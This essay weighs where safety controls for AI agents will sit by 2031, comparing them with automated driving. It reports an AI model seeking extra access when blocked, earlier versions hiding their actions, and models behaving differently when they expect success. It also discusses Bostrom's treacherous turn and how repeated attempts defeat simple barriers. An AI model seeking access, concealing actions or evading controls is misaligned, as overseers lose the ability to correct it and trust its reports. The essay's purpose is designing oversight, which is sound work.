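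AI companies often own both the agent and the place where it works, as port operators do and carmakers don't. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses both for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, separately estimating how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. A company that owns both doesn't have to wait for a partner, which makes controls in the agent's immediate surroundings more likely. But restricted access alone could not rule out any of the six kinds of harm Anthropic examined. The company didn't let the model manage access controls, but the model's work gave it many other opportunities to cause harm.

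Software is also much quicker to change than a road. Karpathy told Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." A highway lane has to stay useful for decades to justify its cost. If a permission system costs $50,000 and saves $10,000 a month, it pays for itself in five months, even if a better model makes it unnecessary after a year. So although progress inside the vehicle was a good reason not to bury magnets in a highway, progress in models is a poor reason to skip a spending limit. This also favors outside controls, at least those that a deployer can install alone. Laws, courts and shared standards still change slowly, as highways do. Deployers can also remove controls as quickly as they add them, so any forecast about their software may be out of date within a few years.

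A car doesn't search for a gap in the barrier, but an AI agent may. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes tried to gain more access during training when something blocked its task. Suppose each attempt to get around a control has a 1 percent chance of success. An agent that makes 200 independent attempts will get through with probability

1 − 0.99^200

or about 87 percent. If a monitor stops the agent after three failed attempts, the chance falls to about 3 percent. An agent that works against its controls therefore makes simple barriers less valuable, and monitoring and shutdown more valuable. It also makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence, because the agent may act differently when it expects to succeed. This difference pushes toward using both kinds of control, with the outside ones where the agent can't edit them.

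The largest difference between driving and AI safety is how far skill makes a system safe. Most harm in driving comes from mistakes, so a driver who sees well and reacts quickly is nearly a safe one. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom warned that as automated cars get smarter and have fewer accidents, the public might wrongly conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." That rule would fail for an AI that behaves well only while it is too weak to get what it wants and then turns on people without warning, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

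Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous long-term goals of that kind. It judged the model to be its best aligned so far but riskier overall than earlier ones, though the risk was still very low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the company's explanation, which compares the model to an experienced mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by leading them on harder climbs.

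Suppose an older model acts harmfully in one task in 10,000. If it does 100,000 tasks a year and each harmful act causes $1,000 of damage, the total is $10,000 a year. Its successor acts harmfully half as often, but people trust it with a million tasks a year and each harmful act causes $5,000 of damage, so the total rises to $250,000.

Better on-board driving made barriers less necessary, but a better AI model can make outside controls more valuable, because people give it more to do. That is a reason to expect AI controls not to follow the pattern in driving. A far more capable agent might also defeat the outside controls, however, and then Bostrom would be right that safety eventually has to depend on good motives.

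### A forecast, function by function

The entries below are judgments about the period to the end of 2031, and a reasonable person could fill in several of them differently. The main location is the place where removing the controls would allow the most additional harm. In the company-run setting, the developer runs the model on its own servers for a known customer. In the open-weight setting, users run a downloaded model themselves. In the open-internet setting, agents from many makers deal with strangers.

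| Function | Company-run | Open-weight | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | The model, with the developer's filters for the most dangerous subjects | Defenses at the likely targets | The service that receives the request |
| Limiting permissions | The deployer's software | The deployer's software, if the deployer is honest | The service the agent visits |
| Establishing identity | The deployer's existing accounts | The bank or other service that deals with the agent | Shared credentials that banks and large platforms accept |
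| Recording actions | Logs kept by the developer and deployer | The deployer's logs, or the targets' records if there are none | Records at the services the agent uses |
| Stopping an agent | The developer's or deployer's servers | Whoever controls the computer it runs on | Services that block it, and hosting companies |
| Assigning liability | Contracts, with courts behind them | Courts, mainly in cases against the user | Courts and payment rules |

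Refusals are the best case for putting a safety control in the model, because a developer can train them once for every customer. For the most dangerous subjects, developers already add filters outside the model. Mowshowitz's review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a very wide range of biology questions going to a weaker model instead of Fable 5. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and a website usually can't tell which model is behind a request, so in those settings the main defenses have to be outside the model. The open-weight entry should change if skilled outside testers, given a month and a generous budget, regularly fail to remove a released model's refusals.

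The forecast for permissions is the most secure of the six. A deployer can set them without anyone else's cooperation, benefits directly, and doesn't have to predict how the model will reason. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a model can judge a request better if it knows a lot about the user, but that giving it this information breaks the rule of least privilege and creates more data to steal. Convenience is the main pressure to loosen permissions, since people who have to approve every action soon approve everything. If insurers charged companies no more when their agents had unlimited access to payments, that would be good evidence that trained judgment had taken over from permissions.

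A model can't establish identity on its own in any setting, because an impostor can make the same statement about itself as an honest agent. Inside a company, ordinary accounts and passwords mostly handle identification. Among strangers, it depends on shared credentials, so this is the function most likely to stall as V2X did. If by 2031 agents trade widely without such credentials and losses are no higher than those from ordinary card fraud, the open-internet entry would be wrong, and reversible payments or some other protection would probably have kept losses low.

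Records should be kept outside the agent for a similar reason. Anthropic saw earlier versions of Mythos Preview hide what they were doing in rare cases, so an agent's own account isn't enough. Developers that run their own models can also make records a condition of use, as Anthropic did when it required Fable 5 customers to allow 30-day data retention. A criminal with an open-weight model won't keep a log, so the only records will be those of the banks and websites involved. The forecast should change if auditors and courts start to accept an agent's own account without a separate log.

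An off-switch has to work when the model's judgment has failed, so it also belongs outside the model. It may need to be automatic, because a person can take too long to react. If a faulty agent makes ten payments a second and a person takes two minutes to stop it, 1,200 payments go out. An automatic limit of 50 payments would stop it after five seconds. Stock markets added similar circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading may have contributed to a sudden fall in prices. The entries for stopping should change if, in real incidents, outside switches repeatedly fail while the models stop themselves.

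A model has no money to pay damages, so liability always falls outside the model, but it is uncertain who will pay. The deployer seems likely to be held liable first because it chooses the model's task and what the model can access. The developer's share may grow as agents work with less supervision, which is the shift Lorente and colleagues describe. With open weights, the developer often has no contract with the user and no way to intervene, so the user is easier to hold liable. A law that makes developers liable by default, even for models that other people run, would change who pays.

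Most of these entries are outside the model, partly because of which functions the list includes. Identity, records and liability would be outside the model under almost any forecast. A list that included noticing a false invoice, asking when instructions are unclear and avoiding needless side effects would put the model first much more often.

### Why one case is not a rule

Someone who knows only the history of automated driving might conclude that control always moves into the agent. A simple formula shows how little one case can support this. If s of n past cases ended with most of the work in the agent, and the forecaster had no opinion beforehand, then a standard estimate for the next case is

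(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Cars alone give an estimate of 2/3, or 67 percent. Airliners, trains, port vehicles and early warehouse robots all relied mostly on their surroundings, and adding them lowers the estimate to 2/7, or 29 percent. Adding mine trucks, which carry their own sensors, raises it to 3/8, or 38 percent. These estimates are not very reliable, because nobody chose the cases at random and each case is a whole industry rather than a separate safety function. But the choice of cases matters, since the estimate from cars alone is more than twice the estimate after adding the next four cases.

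The same caution applies to the table of AI functions, because it relies on reasons that seem to have mattered on the roads but may not all have been real causes. If trains and airliners actually depend on ground systems because of their stopping distance, then ownership and the power to require equipment matter less than they appear to, and the conclusions about AI companies that own both sides are weaker.

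### What will happen and what should

Predicting where controls will sit is different from arguing where they should sit. Narayanan and Kapoor openly combine the two, presenting their view of AI as a description, a prediction and a prescription. A reader can accept their advice to put defenses against misuse outside models and still doubt that anyone will pay for them. Someone can also predict that companies will rely heavily on trained judgment because it is cheap, and think this is a mistake.

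Highway planners had trouble with this distinction too. Their plans stated what they wanted to build, but other people read them as forecasts. Forecasts can also influence what people build. Brooks believes that confident predictions about self-driving cars stopped people from discussing how to equip the roads. Officials may similarly neglect shared identity systems if they assume that models will soon be trustworthy enough on their own. The forecast about where controls will be located could then come true because of that neglect.

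Policy also depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a shared identity system for agents will have added nothing by 2031, and a 20 percent chance that it will have prevented $1 billion in losses. Its expected benefit is $200 million, so if it costs $50 million, a government could reasonably build it even though it will probably add nothing.
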